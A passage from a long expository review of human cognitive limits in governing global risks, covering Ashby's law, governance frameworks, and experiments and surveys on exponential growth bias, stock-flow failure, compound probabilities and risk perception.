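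The other main premise is that harming is easier than helping. *Moral Enhancement*, in Philosophy Now, argues that science has increased people's power to do both, but has increased their power to harm more, so that they could now end all higher life on the planet. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity needs moral improvement, including by biomedical means such as drugs that make people more altruistic, if researchers can find safe and effective ones.

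In *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) grant that people rarely harm others for its own sake, but argue that accidental effects are still more likely to be harmful than beneficial. Similarly, a random knock to a working clock is more likely to stop it than to improve its timekeeping.

This asymmetry does not show how much harm people will do. Average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, even though killing became easier over the same period. Persson and Savulescu could answer that one catastrophe might reverse the gain, but they would need separate evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is.

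The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell object that moral psychology is flexible enough to change through ordinary moral education. The abolition of slavery required people to care about distant strangers, and it happened without any alteration of their biology. The weakness of this reply is that such change can be slow, as it was with abolition, which took generations.

Much of the argument concerns motives rather than cognitive limits in the strict sense, so if it is right, better information would help only a little. More altruism might reduce the temptation to leave the burden of safety to other countries, but more altruism toward compatriots alone could make an arms race worse.

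### Ashby's law

These four arguments rest on history and psychology, but cybernetics, the study of control, offers something closer to a proof. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety. Roughly, a regulator that faces many kinds of disturbance needs many kinds of response.

Suppose overnight rain raises a canal by a whole number of centimetres, from 1 to 12. The towpath is level with the normal waterline, so any rise floods it. The keeper's sluice has four settings, which drain 1, 4, 7 or 10 centimetres.

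| Overnight rise (cm) | Setting the keeper chooses | Rise left over (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7 or 10 | Drain the full rise | 0 |
| 2, 5, 8 or 11 | Drain 1 cm less than the rise | 1 |
| 3, 6, 9 or 12 | Drain 2 cm less than the rise | 2 |

The keeper ends up with three possible water levels, and no cleverness could reduce them to two. At any one setting, different rises leave different levels. A given final level can therefore come from at most four rises, one for each setting. Twelve rises need at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 levels. In general, with D disturbances and R responses,

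number of possible outcomes ≥ D ÷ R.

To restore exactly the same level every morning, the keeper would need 12 settings.

The proof depends on several assumptions, and dropping them suggests ways to cope with few responses. It assumes that a single response never gives the same result for two different disturbances. A pond that absorbed the first few centimetres of any rise would break this condition. The proof also assumes a fixed list of disturbances, but somebody might build a reservoir upstream and prevent the largest rises. Finally, the law concerns the number of different outcomes, regardless of how bad they are. If the towpath were 2 centimetres higher, the four settings would keep it dry every day.

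The example assumes that the keeper knows how much the water has risen before choosing a setting. A keeper who had to guess would do worse. The regulator also need not be a single person. If three keepers each have four different settings, they have 12 between them, provided that they coordinate. So the law limits what a whole organisation can do and implies nothing about one human brain.

### From the canal to the world

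*A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) gives a version of the law in which a governance system needs more potential variety than the system it governs. This is a stronger requirement than the one in the canal example. A thermostat with two responses, on and off, has far less variety than the air in a house, but it can keep the house comfortable because it needs to counter only the disturbances that affect the temperature. Applying the law to the world would require a list of the disturbances that could cause a catastrophe and the responses available for each, which nobody has compiled.

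Fisher and Sandberg point out that governments are part of the network they are trying to manage, so their own actions come back to affect them. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some authorities were overconfident. People later took this as evidence that the authorities were ignorant, and some refused masks or vaccines. Infections rose, and governments imposed stricter measures, which provoked demonstrations. Fisher and Sandberg do not conclude, however, that people cannot govern the world.

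They propose five conditions for governing global catastrophic risks:

- officials must recognise that certainty and full control are usually unavailable
- they must be able to decide quickly and change course
- they must monitor the system and act on what they learn
- people and countries must cooperate
- societies must prepare for shocks before they happen

Fisher and Sandberg know of no existing governance system that meets all five conditions. But governments eradicated smallpox and phased out most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer without such a system. Either the conditions are not necessary for every global danger, or these dangers were unusually easy to address. Fisher and Sandberg also rated 14 proposed approaches against the conditions, based on their own judgement rather than trials.

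*The Human Governance Problem* (Atreides, 2023) does not use Ashby's law and reaches a much stronger conclusion, that humanity needs artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like breadth, consciousness and free will) whose capacity can grow with the problems it faces. Atreides argues that social systems keep growing more complex while human "cognitive bandwidth" stays limited, and that people fall back on biased shortcuts when a problem exceeds that bandwidth. On this view, adding rules makes the system more complex still, and hiring consultants only brings in more people with the same limits.

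One example is the American tariff schedule, which is 4,334 pages long. But nobody needs to hold all of it in mind, because an importer of umbrellas can look up umbrellas. Another is the Colorado River. Under a system dating from 1922, states allocate 15 million acre-feet of its water a year, which is more than its average flow. This shortfall is easy to understand, but each state has a reason to defend its share, and would still have it even if a machine produced a flawless report.

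Atreides also writes that groups can achieve superintelligence if they work in ways that reduce bias. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no existing method can give governments the capacity they need. Atreides is chief operating officer of AGI Laboratory, which is developing the kind of system the paper recommends.

### Managing without full understanding

The arguments above tend to assume that a manager must understand a system to control it. Three research traditions give reasons to doubt this.

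Gerd Gigerenzer's defence of simple rules is the most direct challenge to these arguments. One of his favourite examples is dividing money equally among investments. In 2009 the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this rule with 14 more elaborate methods, and none did consistently better. The elaborate methods had to estimate future returns from past prices, and errors in those estimates cancelled out the methods' theoretical advantage. For 25 investments, the economists calculated that the standard method would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal division.

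Fisher and Sandberg give the example of rice farmers in Bali, who follow a simple rule of copying their most successful neighbours and whose farms have survived centuries of war and political change. The rule works because harvests come regularly, farmers can see one another's fields, and one farmer's mistake does not ruin the island. Great powers have never exchanged nuclear strikes, so nobody can learn to survive such a war by copying those who did it best. Simple rules may still be useful against such dangers, but people would have to choose them by argument.

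The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on US Navy ships in the 1980s. When a ship was near land, two sailors took sightings of landmarks, another recorded them, and another drew the lines on a chart. The ship's position was where the lines met. No sailor could have worked it out alone fast enough. On one voyage, the main compass failed as the ship was entering harbour. After some confused attempts, the crew settled into an efficient way of sharing the extra arithmetic, though nobody had designed it.

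A ship's crew can navigate without any one member doing the whole calculation, so the limits of one mind do not by themselves establish the limits of a society. But the crew has a common goal, good charts and quickly learns of any mistake, while people managing global technology have rival goals and no comparable chart. Division of labour can also hide consequences, as Günther Anders feared, and a crew organised in the same way could launch a missile without anyone thinking through the result.

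The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied *polycentric* governance, in which many authorities with overlapping powers manage a shared problem. In the mid-twentieth century, pumping from West Basin, an underground water supply near Los Angeles, was drawing in seawater. Water companies and cities negotiated limits through the courts. A new district charged for pumping and bought replacement water, and the county injected fresh water near the coast to hold back the sea, so no single authority had to understand or control everything.

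West Basin also shows a limit of this approach. Local authorities solved their own problem partly by adding to someone else's, because some of the imported water came from the overcommitted Colorado River. The users were also identifiable, the damage was gradual, and courts could enforce agreements. By contrast, if any one country could release a dangerous pathogen, careful rules in all the others would not be enough. The least enthusiastic party to an international agreement also tends to limit what everyone does, which Fisher and Sandberg call the "Law of the Least Ambitious Programme".

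### Observations that would count against the premises

Most of the premises are empirical, although their authors seldom specified what would refute them. The table suggests some tests.

| Premise | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Laws usually adapt long after technology changes (Ogburn) | Across many technologies, suitable rules usually arrive within a few years of the need, as dated by judges who do not know when the rules passed |
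| People hold back from harm because they can picture it (Anders) | Officials who cannot picture the victims are as cautious as those who can |
| Predictive knowledge falls behind technical knowledge (Jonas) | Forecasts made before new technologies spread usually identify their main side effects |
| Evolved morals keep concern narrow (Persson and Savulescu) | Ordinary education leads large populations to make lasting sacrifices for distant or future people |
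| Growing complexity makes people govern worse (Atreides) | Governments with more complex tasks make no more serious errors than others with similar resources |

Two parts of the arguments cannot be tested this way. Ashby's law is a mathematical result, so observations can show only whether a real situation meets its assumptions. Jonas's duty to preserve humanity is a moral claim, which people could accept even if foresight turned out to be excellent.

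The tests would also need to distinguish cognitive limits from motives, since a law could come late because officials did not understand the risk or because delay served their interests. Researchers could compare officials who received a clear warning with similar officials who did not. If both groups delayed equally, better understanding would be unlikely to prevent delays. Researchers could also look at cases in which acting early would not have harmed the officials or their supporters. Delay in those cases would be better evidence of a cognitive limit, provided that the officials had the staff and legal powers to act.

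## Laboratory experiments on growth, delay and compound failure

Laboratory experiments can remove most of the motives people have for misjudging a danger. Participants do not own shares in a polluting factory or face an election, so if they get an answer wrong, they have probably misunderstood something or not tried very hard. Since the 1970s, psychologists have used such experiments to test how well people judge steady growth, accumulation, delayed effects and combined probabilities.

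### Where growth leads

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index with yearly values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so the correct answer was about 22,000, but most people guessed far less. Across the experiments, it was common for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. This tendency to judge exponential growth as if it were closer to linear is called *exponential growth bias*.

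Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe a simple model of these guesses. Leaving out a minor adjustment, if a quantity really multiplies by g in each period, people continue the series as if it multiplied by

g^β, with β typically below 0.2.

A person with a β of 0.2 would expect a quantity that doubles every year to take five years to double. For the pollution index, the formula gives a guess of about 400. Showing people more of the series did not help, as the title of the 1978 paper reports.

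In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) argues that the 1975 experiment had serious design flaws, which scientists overlooked when they cited the experiment to explain the Covid-19 pandemic. He still thinks its conclusion was right, and experiments with other designs support it. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, whether they answered by pointing or by giving a number.

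*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an experiment with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of whom studied scientific or technical subjects. It took place in March 2020, while Switzerland's schools and most of its shops were closed. The researchers told all the students that a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease, then randomly divided them into four groups and described the same epidemic to each group in different terms.

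| Information and question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow 26% a day. How many after 30 days? | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases double every 3 days. How many after 30 days? | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases grow 26% a day. How long until 1 million? | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Cases double every 3 days. How long until 1 million? | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

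A student who added 26 per cent of the original 974 cases every day would have reached about 8,600. The median guess of 15,000 is much closer to this figure than to the correct answer, and corresponds to growth of less than 10 per cent a day.

The students also estimated the benefit of measures such as hand-washing and social distancing, which would slow growth to 9 per cent a day, or doubling about every eight days. These measures would prevent about 985,000 cases within the month. The median estimate was 8,600 among students given growth rates and 82,000 among those given doubling times. Students did much better when asked how much time the measures would gain. The correct answer was about 50 days, and the median estimates were 60 days with growth rates and 50 with doubling times.

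Among the students who estimated cases, 83 per cent of those given growth rates and 91 per cent of those given doubling times thought that other people's answers were too low. Most answers in both groups were still too low.

Good answers to questions about time may overstate how well people understand growth. Suppose a student mistakes growth of 26 per cent a day for 20 per cent. She will expect about 231,000 cases after 30 days, less than a quarter of the true figure. But she will expect the country to reach 1 million cases after 38 days, only eight days later than it does. Asking about time may therefore reduce the damage from a misunderstanding without correcting the misunderstanding itself. That could be enough for a government that mainly needs to know how long it has to act.

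A later paper, *Intuition and exponential growth*, reports identical figures for the questions about cases, so it does not appear to be an independent replication. Older research also found that presentation matters. Population density, for example, can be expressed as people per square kilometre, which rises as the population grows, or as land per person, which falls. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people made considerably smaller errors with falling series, though only about a quarter of those who worked with numbers met the mathematical standard.

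The scale of a graph also affects how well people understand it. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the number by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of hypothetical epidemics and estimated the cases on day 30. They were much more accurate with a logarithmic scale. However, *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people who had to describe what a graph showed made more errors with that scale. A health ministry might therefore need different graphs for reporting current cases and for warning people about next month.

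### From better estimates to support for action

Correcting people's estimates affects policy only if it changes what they support. It may not, because concern may rise little as the number of victims rises, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three online studies in late March 2020 to test whether correcting Americans' estimates of the virus's growth changed their support for social distancing.

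In the first study, participants estimated the number of American coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by about 46 per cent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. This difference suggests that poor arithmetic was not the only cause of the error. The two groups may have followed different news, or wanted to believe different things.

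The researchers then tried two corrections, one of which was a short warning that many people wrongly imagine the virus spreading at a steady pace, although American cases were doubling every three days. Participants who read it gave estimates that curved upwards more than a control group's, and they supported social distancing more.

The other correction was to have people estimate future cases in steps. All participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. In the control condition, people made the estimate in one step. The others first estimated the number on four intermediate dates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher on average, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

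If the corrections had done nothing, differences in support this large would have arisen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the corrections had some effect, but the article does not report its size.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, repeated the forecasting exercise with 124 German students in November 2020. Politicians and journalists had been talking about exponential growth for months by then, but the students still underestimated it. Some students worked through the intermediate dates, and their estimates averaged 142 per cent higher than those of the other students.

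The effect on their opinions was less consistent. Students who had received help were more supportive of limits on social contact, but the researchers found no significant difference in support for closing restaurants, compulsory masks or partly remote teaching. With only about 60 people in each group, they could easily have missed small effects. Testing four measures also made it more likely that at least one would show a positive result by chance. Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and suspected that 10 to 15 per cent of the participants had answered carelessly, which would have inflated the estimates.

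Real epidemics do not keep growing at a constant rate, which makes these experiments harder to interpret. The German students worked from American figures of about 25,000 cases on 22 March 2020 and 50,000 on 25 March. Five more doublings would have produced 1.6 million cases by 9 April, but the United States had fewer than half a million confirmed cases on that date, partly because people had begun to stay at home. A participant who gave a low estimate may have expected growth to slow. The experiments test whether people can work out the consequences of constant growth, but a forecaster must also judge how long that growth will last. Researchers would need to examine the records of people who forecast AI progress to find out whether they show the same bias.

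While preparing a systematic review, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*) found only about a dozen studies of exponential growth bias in epidemics by February 2022, two years into the pandemic. Not all of these studies tested a way to correct the bias.

### How quantities build up

A *stock* is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the water in a bath. *Flows* are what enters and leaves it. Over any period,

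change in stock = inflow − outflow.

A stock keeps rising as long as its inflow exceeds its outflow, even if the inflow is shrinking. People show *stock-flow failure* when they fail to infer from the flows how the stock changes.

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a graph of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. All the students had taken calculus. Nearly all could read the graph: 96 per cent correctly identified the minute when the most people entered, and 95 per cent the minute when the most left. But only 44 per cent could tell when the most people were in the store, and 31 per cent when the fewest were.

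Students could work out from the graph when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest without adding anything up. More people entered than left until minute 13, and after that more left than entered, so the store was fullest at minute 13. It was emptiest at the end, because the gap between the two lines was clearly larger after minute 13 than before. The most common wrong answers were minute 8, when the store was filling fastest, and minute 17, when it was emptying fastest. These students seem to have assumed that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. Cronin and his co-authors call this the *correlation heuristic*.

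The error was hard to remove. Shortening the graph to 12 minutes did not significantly improve the answers, and neither did replacing it with a table or a written description. A version about water in a bath was no easier, although that comparison involved only a few dozen students. In another experiment, 32 undergraduates could leave an hour-long session as soon as they had answered everything correctly. On their first attempt, 16 per cent knew when the store was fullest and 13 per cent when it was emptiest, no better than a group without this incentive. The experimenter told them which answers were wrong and let them try again, but some still had not succeeded when the hour ended.

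People also made the mistake in an extremely simple case. Thirty-seven undergraduates were told that a store starts empty and that ten people enter and five leave each minute. They had to write down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time.

A similar error affects judgements about climate change. In a 2007 study, John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney asked 212 graduate students at MIT what future emissions would stabilise the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Of these students, 84 per cent gave answers that violated conservation of mass. Typically, their answers had more carbon dioxide entering the atmosphere than leaving it, even though the total had stopped rising.

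*Knowing how and knowing when* (Sterner, Adawi and colleagues, 2019) puts carbon dioxide emissions at about 36 billion tonnes a year and natural uptake at about 18 billion. If emissions held steady at 36 billion, the atmosphere would still gain 18 billion tonnes a year. At that rate of uptake, emissions would have to halve before the total in the atmosphere stopped rising. People who mistakenly think the total follows emissions will expect it to level off as soon as emissions do, so waiting until the damage is obvious before cutting emissions seems sensible to them. But the gas that caused the damage would still be in the atmosphere, and modest cuts would only slow the rise.

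Other dangers can accumulate in the same way. If researchers find 100 new flaws in a country's software in one week and programmers repair 60, the backlog grows by 40. If researchers find only 80 the next week and programmers again repair 60, an official might report an improvement, but the backlog still grows by 20.

### The same problem in words

Other researchers have found that much of the difficulty comes from the task's format. In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, Fischer and Degen tested 277 people in Germany, including members of the general public. In the original format, which used graphs, 16 per cent of solutions were correct. When they described similar problems in words, with few or no numbers, 86 per cent were correct.

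In one of these problems, a bath with a leaking drain has filled to the right level after ten minutes, and participants had to decide how to keep it there. Of them, 98 per cent knew to turn the tap down a little. A more technical question about carbon dioxide was harder, but 70 per cent answered it correctly. Some people understood the answer but could not draw it. In a task that required equal inflow and outflow, 22 per cent drew the flows as two parallel lines, one above the other.

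The bath problem is easier partly because most people have turned down a tap before, not only because of its wording. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people do not understand accumulation at all.

Sterner and his co-authors suggest that people understand the principle but often do not realise when they need it. They gave a climate task with graphs to 214 people on a free online course about sustainability, and 21 per cent chose the correct answer. They then asked one group of these people directly how emissions and uptake must be related for carbon dioxide to stabilise, and 54 per cent were right. A second group answered the equivalent question about a bath, and 70 per cent were right. A third group read an explanation that compared the atmosphere to a bath, but they did not do significantly better when they tried the original task again.

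Failing to recognise the problem is less alarming than failing to understand it, and a good adviser could correct the first failure with one question. But that failure can still cause trouble in government, because officials often receive information about a danger as graphs and tables, without a note explaining which principle applies.

It is also uncertain whether misunderstanding accumulation leads people to oppose action. Of the participants who answered a question about climate policy, 93 per cent wanted strong action to reduce emissions immediately, although most had failed the climate task. They had chosen a course on sustainability, so they were not typical, but their answers show that people can support prompt action without understanding the arithmetic. Some participants made a mistake that favours more action, because they thought emissions must fall below uptake to make up for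 past emissions before the total could stabilise.

### Acting when effects are delayed

A stock is harder to control when decisions take weeks to have an effect. Sterman (1989) studied this problem with the *beer distribution game*, a teaching exercise from MIT.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders more from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Orders and deliveries both take time to arrive. Each week, a player pays half a dollar for each case of beer in stock and a dollar for each case owed but not yet delivered. The team with the lowest total cost wins, so teammates have the same goal. But they may not discuss their decisions, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

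In the game, customers buy four cases of beer a week at first, then eight a week from the fifth week until the end. This small change caused large swings in orders. As stocks ran out, players ordered more and more, then almost stopped ordering when far too much beer arrived. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, a rise of 28 cases after customer purchases had risen by only four. In the games that Sterman analysed, teams' costs were on average about ten times as high as they would have been under a well-chosen ordering rule.

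The players' main mistake was to overlook beer they had already ordered. A player with an empty shelf orders extra, sees no delivery the following week and orders extra again, and then everything arrives weeks later. When Sterman asked players afterwards to sketch what customers had bought, most drew large swings, blaming customers for fluctuations that the players themselves had created.

Mistrust may add to the problem. In 2014 Rachel Croson, Sterman and colleagues published experiments in which customers bought the same amount every week and all the players knew this in advance. Orders still fluctuated. They became steadier when the researchers reduced uncertainty about what teammates would do, and when players began with extra stock. So players may over-order because they forget the beer already on its way, a cognitive error, or because they expect their partners to panic, a coordination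 problem. The governments that banned food exports in 2007 and 2008 may have had similarly mixed reasons.

Cronin and colleagues cite research, including Sterman's, which found that people often learn slowly in such systems, even with repeated attempts, unlimited time and rewards for doing well. These findings do not settle whether better-designed simulators can teach people.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner used much more complicated simulations. In a study published in 1983, he and his colleagues asked 48 people to act as mayor of Lohhausen, an imaginary town of a few thousand inhabitants with its own watch factory. Each participant governed for ten simulated years over eight sessions of about two hours. Participants had almost dictatorial powers over matters such as taxes, housing and the factory, and were told only to look after the town's well-being.

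Some mayors left the town prosperous, while others ruined its finances. The successful ones asked more questions about why things happened and checked their ideas before relying on them. The less successful ones often jumped from one problem to another, or concentrated on a minor matter they felt able to handle while the town's main problems got worse.

In another of Dörner's simulations, 12 people tried to improve life in Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa. Many improved medical care and the food supply, and at first things went well. The population then grew beyond what the land could feed, and famine followed. The participants had treated the early results as success, but the same measures led to the famine.

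Nobody in these simulations had voters to please or rivals to beat, so bad incentives do not explain the failures. But the results are difficult to score, because no one knew the best possible outcome for Lohhausen, and a decision counted as a mistake only because it turned out badly in the researchers' model. Participants also governed alone and without experience, while a real mayor has a treasurer and engineers.

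Later research found large differences between people. In 1992 Harald Schaub and Stefan Strohschneider reported that experienced managers did better than students in a simulation of a West African region, although neither group knew the setting. Dörner's group had found that intelligence tests did not predict success in Lohhausen, but a 2015 meta-analysis by Matthias Stadler and colleagues found a moderate correlation between intelligence and performance across many such simulations. If some people do much better than others, a poor average does not show the limit of what people can do, and who is in charge may matter a lot.

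### Combining probabilities

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets. In each pair, one bet depended on a single event and the other on a series of events. The best-known examples involve drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back before the next draw.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
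| Draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 0.9⁷ = 48% |
| Draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% |

Most people preferred seven successes in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one success in seven, choosing the less likely event both times. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for a series stay too close to the probability of each event in it. When each draw has a 90 per cent chance of success, they therefore overestimate the chance that all seven will succeed, and when each has a 10 per cent chance, they underestimate the chance that at least one will.

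People who reason this way about technology will be too confident in plans that need many things to go right, and will underestimate how likely something is to go wrong in a system with many parts or over many years. If an accident has a 1 per cent chance each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one accident over 50 years is about 40 per cent.

The same bias can also make people too worried. If each step that a terrorist must take to cause a pandemic seems fairly likely to succeed, people may overestimate the chance that all the steps will succeed.

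Bar-Hillel's bets show the direction of the error better than its size, and choosing a 48 per cent chance of winning over a 50 per cent one barely reduces a person's expected winnings. In 2013 Håkan Nilsson, Jörg Rieskamp and Mirjam Jenny asked people for numerical estimates instead. They also found that people overestimated the chance of several events all happening, even after more experience with the separate events. Reminding people of the separate probabilities reduced the error, so part of the difficulty was keeping the numbers in mind.

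Anyone with a calculator can multiply 0.9 by itself seven times, but they have to know that multiplication is the right method and check that the events are independent. Failures of safeguards are not independent when the safeguards share a weakness.

### Tools, advisers and connected risks

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who worked alone in a single sitting. Schonger and Sele asked their students not to use calculators and paid them the same amount whatever they answered. Guesses made under these conditions are weak evidence of what a ministry with spreadsheets would conclude.

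But people may not use a tool if they think they can manage without one. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy, even when paid for good answers. The researchers also point out that a pocket calculator helps with arithmetic but not with a misunderstanding of how growth works. In 2017 Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff reported that people were overconfident about questions on exponential growth and about their ability to answer them with a spreadsheet, so they undervalued help that would have improved their answers.

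A leader who does not see the need for a calculation may fail to ask for one, or may dismiss an adviser whose figure seems absurdly high. The experiments on growth did not test this, because participants had no advisers.

Lammers and colleagues cite evidence that living with rapid growth can make people more responsive to information that corrects the bias. The evidence comes from Israel in the early 1980s, when prices were rising extremely fast. Gaining similar experience of pandemics would mean suffering through several of them.

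Experiments about AI progress or connected technological risks are very hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. A useful one might give participants the facts about a hospital, a power station and a telephone network, then ask what would happen if a software fault shut one of them down. The researchers could tell some participants how the three depend on one another and leave others to work it out. Existing experiments mostly supply the growth rate, the flows or the odds, which people facing a new danger often have to work out for themselves.

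## Surveys and questionnaire experiments on how people rate large dangers

Unlike the problems in the experiments on growth and accumulation, most questions about how worrying a danger is have no right answer. Researchers therefore study what people's ratings depend on, and whether people who say they are worried about a danger want anything done about it.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein developed the *psychometric method* for studying how people perceive technological risks. For a study published in 1978, they and two colleagues recruited 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses. The participants rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine scales. Two of the scales covered whether people face the risk voluntarily and whether it kills them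 one at a time or in large numbers.

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that replaces a set of correlated scales with a few underlying dimensions, much as a school might combine marks in algebra, geometry and arithmetic into one mark for mathematics. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic reported that two dimensions summarised much of the pattern in ratings of 81 hazards:

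- *Dread* combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits.
- *Unfamiliarity*, which Slovic called "unknown risk", combines being new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to cause harm.

Nuclear weapons scored near the top for dread, and DNA technology scored near the top for unfamiliarity. People wanted stricter government regulation of the hazards they dreaded more, while unfamiliarity made less difference.

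On this model, an engineered pathogen should alarm people greatly, because it would be new, invisible, hard to control and potentially catastrophic. AI is harder to place, because its ratings will depend on what people picture. A chatbot used to draft letters should score low for dread, because its users chose it and can stop. An AI system that nobody could control should score high on both dimensions. Someone could therefore use AI every day and still want strict rules for it.

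The early studies also compared the public with experts. League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while 15 specialists in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. League members thought that nuclear power killed very few people in an average year but that a disastrous year could kill enormous numbers, so simple ignorance does not explain their ranking. The experts' ratings mostly followed annual deaths, which are a poor guide to a danger that could kill millions but has not yet done so. The League members' idea of risk was more useful for such dangers, whether or not they were right about nuclear power.

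The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the two dimensions seem to explain so much mainly because researchers averaged everyone's ratings before analysing them. When he analysed individuals' ratings, the dimensions explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk. The method is therefore better at predicting which hazards a population will fear than which people will fear them. Sjöberg improved his predictions by adding a question about whether a technology interferes with nature.

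### What comes to mind and how it feels

People who judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples are using the *availability heuristic*. In another 1978 study, Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. Participants overestimated rare and dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimated common ones that get little publicity, such as diabetes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Some of this pattern would appear even without the heuristic, because people who are unsure of a number tend to guess near the middle of the range.

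The availability heuristic could raise or lower people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is if it has never happened. It should seem unlikely because nobody can remember one, but films have given most people a vivid picture of machines turning on their makers.

Slovic and his colleagues later proposed the *affect heuristic*, in which people judge how risky and how useful something is from their general feeling about it. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although the text had not mentioned risk. Similarly, those who read that the risk was low tended to raise their estimate of the benefits. Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much larger sample in 2022 and found broadly the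 same pattern.

Risk and benefit often go together, because people usually accept a very dangerous technology only if it is very useful. But someone who relies on the affect heuristic tends to assume that more useful technologies are less risky. A person who finds an AI system helpful at work may therefore conclude that AI is safe, though its usefulness is little evidence of that.

### Numbers of victims

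Scope insensitivity is easiest to describe with a formula. Suppose that concern depends on the number of victims, n, as follows:

concern = n^a, with a between 0 and 1.

If concern is proportional to the number of victims raised to the power a, a disaster with 100 times as many victims causes 100 times as much concern when a is 1, but only 10 times as much when a is 0.5. Slovic and his colleagues call this slower growth in concern *psychophysical numbing*, by analogy with the senses, since an added candle is obvious in a dark room but hard to notice in a room that already has a hundred.

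In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000 lives, or about $1,100 per life. When it threatened 290,000 people, the median answer was 100,000 lives, or $100 per life. Participants seem to have judged the institute largely by the share of victims it would save. This mistake differs from ignoring the number of lives altogether, but both would lead a government to spend too little per life on the largest dangers.

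In the best-known example, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migratory birds were drowning. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers also told people that the deaths amounted to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the birds. A shopper who focused on the percentages would have seen little difference. Exxon funded the study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on dead wildlife. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys and found that, unlike in the bird study, people in most of them offered significantly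 more for a larger benefit, although the increase was often small.

A related finding, the *identifiable victim effect*, has held up less well. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 to help a named, pictured girl in Mali, but only $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the study with about a thousand people in 2023 and found no such difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had found a very small average effect, a correlation of about 0.05. Adding a photograph to a campaign about pandemics or AI would therefore probably do little to make people care.

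### Why extinction does not stand out

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the second and third is much greater than between the first and second, because only extinction would eliminate all future generations.

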